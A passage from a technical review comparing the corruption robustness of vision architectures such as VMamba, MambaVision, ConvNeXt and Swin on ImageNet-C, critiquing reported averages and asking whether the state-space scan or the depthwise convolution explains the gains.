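The scores come from 5,000 images that were probably easy to classify. The smallest ViT scores 426 on contrast. Its error can't exceed 100%, so ResNet-50 must have misclassified less than a quarter of the low-contrast images. In Zhou and colleagues' table, a ResNet-50 misclassified almost half of such images. If Malik and colleagues reused the images from their patch-dropping tests, ResNet-50's clean accuracy was 96.7%, close to the newer networks' accuracy, which makes ResNet-50 look stronger than it is.

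The paper's averages for MambaVision are also wrong. It reports 66.6, 50.5 and 49.6 for the three sizes over all 19 corruptions, but the individual scores average 73.5, 67.3 and 60.4. The reported figures would make MambaVision-S the best of the small networks, but with the correct average it is behind VMamba-S, ConvNeXt-S and Swin-S.

VMamba and ConvNeXt are close on blur and digital corruptions at every size. VMamba consistently leads on weather corruptions, by 12 to 14 points, almost entirely because of frost and fog. Both networks classify 83.8% of clean images correctly at the base size, so better general recognition can't explain this lead. It may be related to image-dependent mixing, since Swin and MambaVision also beat ConvNeXt on frost at every size. But DeiT-B led ConvNeXt-B by at most 1.5 points on frost and fog in Zhou and colleagues' table, so the pattern doesn't hold for all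 networks with image-dependent mixing.

VMamba's results on noise are erratic. VMamba-S is far ahead of ConvNeXt-S, but VMamba-T is slightly behind ConvNeXt-T. VMamba-B is worse on noise than VMamba-S, though VMamba-B would have the lower average if the three noise corruptions were excluded. With one trained network per size, these inconsistencies could partly be chance.

MambaVision does surprisingly badly on noise, with scores 1.8 to 2.7 times as high as VMamba's, depending on model size. It does slightly better than VMamba on weather. Its first two stages use convolution, and its last two use Mamba mixers followed by self-attention. Both of these later mixers might filter noise, but the results show that using them in late stages doesn't guarantee robustness. The poor noise scores could be due to the early layers or the training, and these results can't separate the two.

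Malik and colleagues also found that VMamba usually did better than Swin at detecting objects and labelling regions in corrupted images. VMamba-T beat even the larger Swin-S on most corruptions. Part of that lead comes from general accuracy, because VMamba-T also detects objects better on clean images, with an average precision of 47.3 against Swin-S's 44.8.

### How much credit the scan deserves

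VMamba's blocks contain a depthwise convolution as well as the scan. In the original block, as *SUM* (2024) describes it, the tokens pass through a linear layer, a depthwise convolution and a nonlinearity before the scan. A second branch then multiplies the result by another function of the same tokens. The block has no separate channel MLP. VMamba's developers later removed the second branch, added a channel MLP and reduced the state from 16 numbers to one. They also removed the depthwise convolution but later restored it.

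That convolution could explain most of VMamba's lead over Swin. VMamba-T's raw error of 40.0 converts to a normalized mCE of about 53 to 54, based on the ratios of normalized to raw error for DeiT-S and Swin-T. The depthwise convolution that Tian and colleagues added to Swin-T lowers its mCE from 62.0 to 55.3, close to VMamba-T's estimated value, without any scan. ConvNeXt-T matches VMamba-T, at 53.2.

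The results on individual corruptions fit this explanation. In Malik and colleagues' results, VMamba-T's largest leads over Swin-T are on JPEG compression (62 points) and pixelation (29 points). Depthwise convolution also helped DeiT-S most on pixelation.

*MambaOut* (2024) removes the state-space scan from the Mamba mixer, which applies a convolution, a nonlinearity and the scan in sequence. It keeps a 7 × 7 depthwise convolution, applied to some of the channels, inside a similar gated block. According to Kousar and Zia, MambaOut matches the original on ImageNet classification. They also cite work that attributes much of Mamba's success in vision to its block design and its forget gate, the factor $\bar{A}$ that makes the state fade. Comparing MambaOut with a matched Mamba network on ImageNet-C would directly test what the scan adds under corruption.

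A trained network can rely on its scans even if another network could learn to do without them. Kousar and Zia found that removing a single mixer from MambaVision lowered clean accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.3 points on average, but removing all the mixers of one type lowered it by 3.7 to 8.4 times the sum of the individual drops.

They also replaced $B$, $C$ and $\Delta$ with averages over many images, which turns the selective scan into a static mixer. Doing this in all the Mamba mixers at once removed 20% to 32% of their contribution to clean accuracy, mainly through $B$ and $C$. Most of that contribution therefore doesn't depend on adapting the scan's weights to each image. This weakens the case that image-dependent scanning explains MambaVision's strengths, though the share lost could be different under corruption.

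### Replacing one scan with another

Nguyen, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *MuonSSM*, came closer to a controlled swap. They trained MambaVision-T with Mamba, Gated DeltaNet or LongHorn scans and kept the attention and patch layers unchanged. Mamba adds each token to a fading memory, while Gated DeltaNet and LongHorn also correct what the memory already holds for similar tokens.

They then modified each scan in two ways. MuonSSM rescales every update to the memory, and it adds momentum, so that earlier updates continue to influence later ones. The rescaling ought to help against noise spikes. Each update is a matrix with one nonzero singular value, and the method divides the matrix by its size before applying

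$$\rho(\sigma) = 3.4445\,\sigma - 4.7750\,\sigma^3 + 2.0315\,\sigma^5.$$

After the division, $\sigma = 1$ for all but tiny updates, and $\rho(1) = 0.70$. A token with features three times as large therefore changes the memory no more than an ordinary one. Momentum counteracts this benefit by making noisy updates last longer.

| Scan in MambaVision-T | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | mCE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
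| Gated DeltaNet | 79.92 | 11.85 | 114.12 |
| Gated DeltaNet, MuonSSM | 80.31 | 12.33 | 113.56 |
| Mamba | 81.08 | 12.31 | 112.84 |
| Mamba, MuonSSM | 81.19 | 12.57 | 112.52 |
| LongHorn | 81.63 | 13.12 | 111.68 |
| LongHorn, MuonSSM | 82.01 | 13.53 | 111.24 |

The reduction in mCE is only 0.3 to 0.6 points, though Nguyen and colleagues describe it as significant. The six networks rank in the same order by mCE as by clean accuracy, so the better scans seem to improve recognition in general. The suggestion that MuonSSM makes the network rely less on texture is based mainly on example images of a drawn shark and a stylized goldfish.

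The ImageNet-C scores are hard to believe. An mCE above 100 means more errors than AlexNet, yet in Malik and colleagues' tests MambaVision-T made fewer errors than ResNet-50. Testing only at the highest severity would lower accuracy, but probably not to 12%, so a fault in the image processing is more likely. A corrected evaluation could also replace the scan in these six networks with convolution and self-attention in turn, to compare all three mixers in the same backbone.
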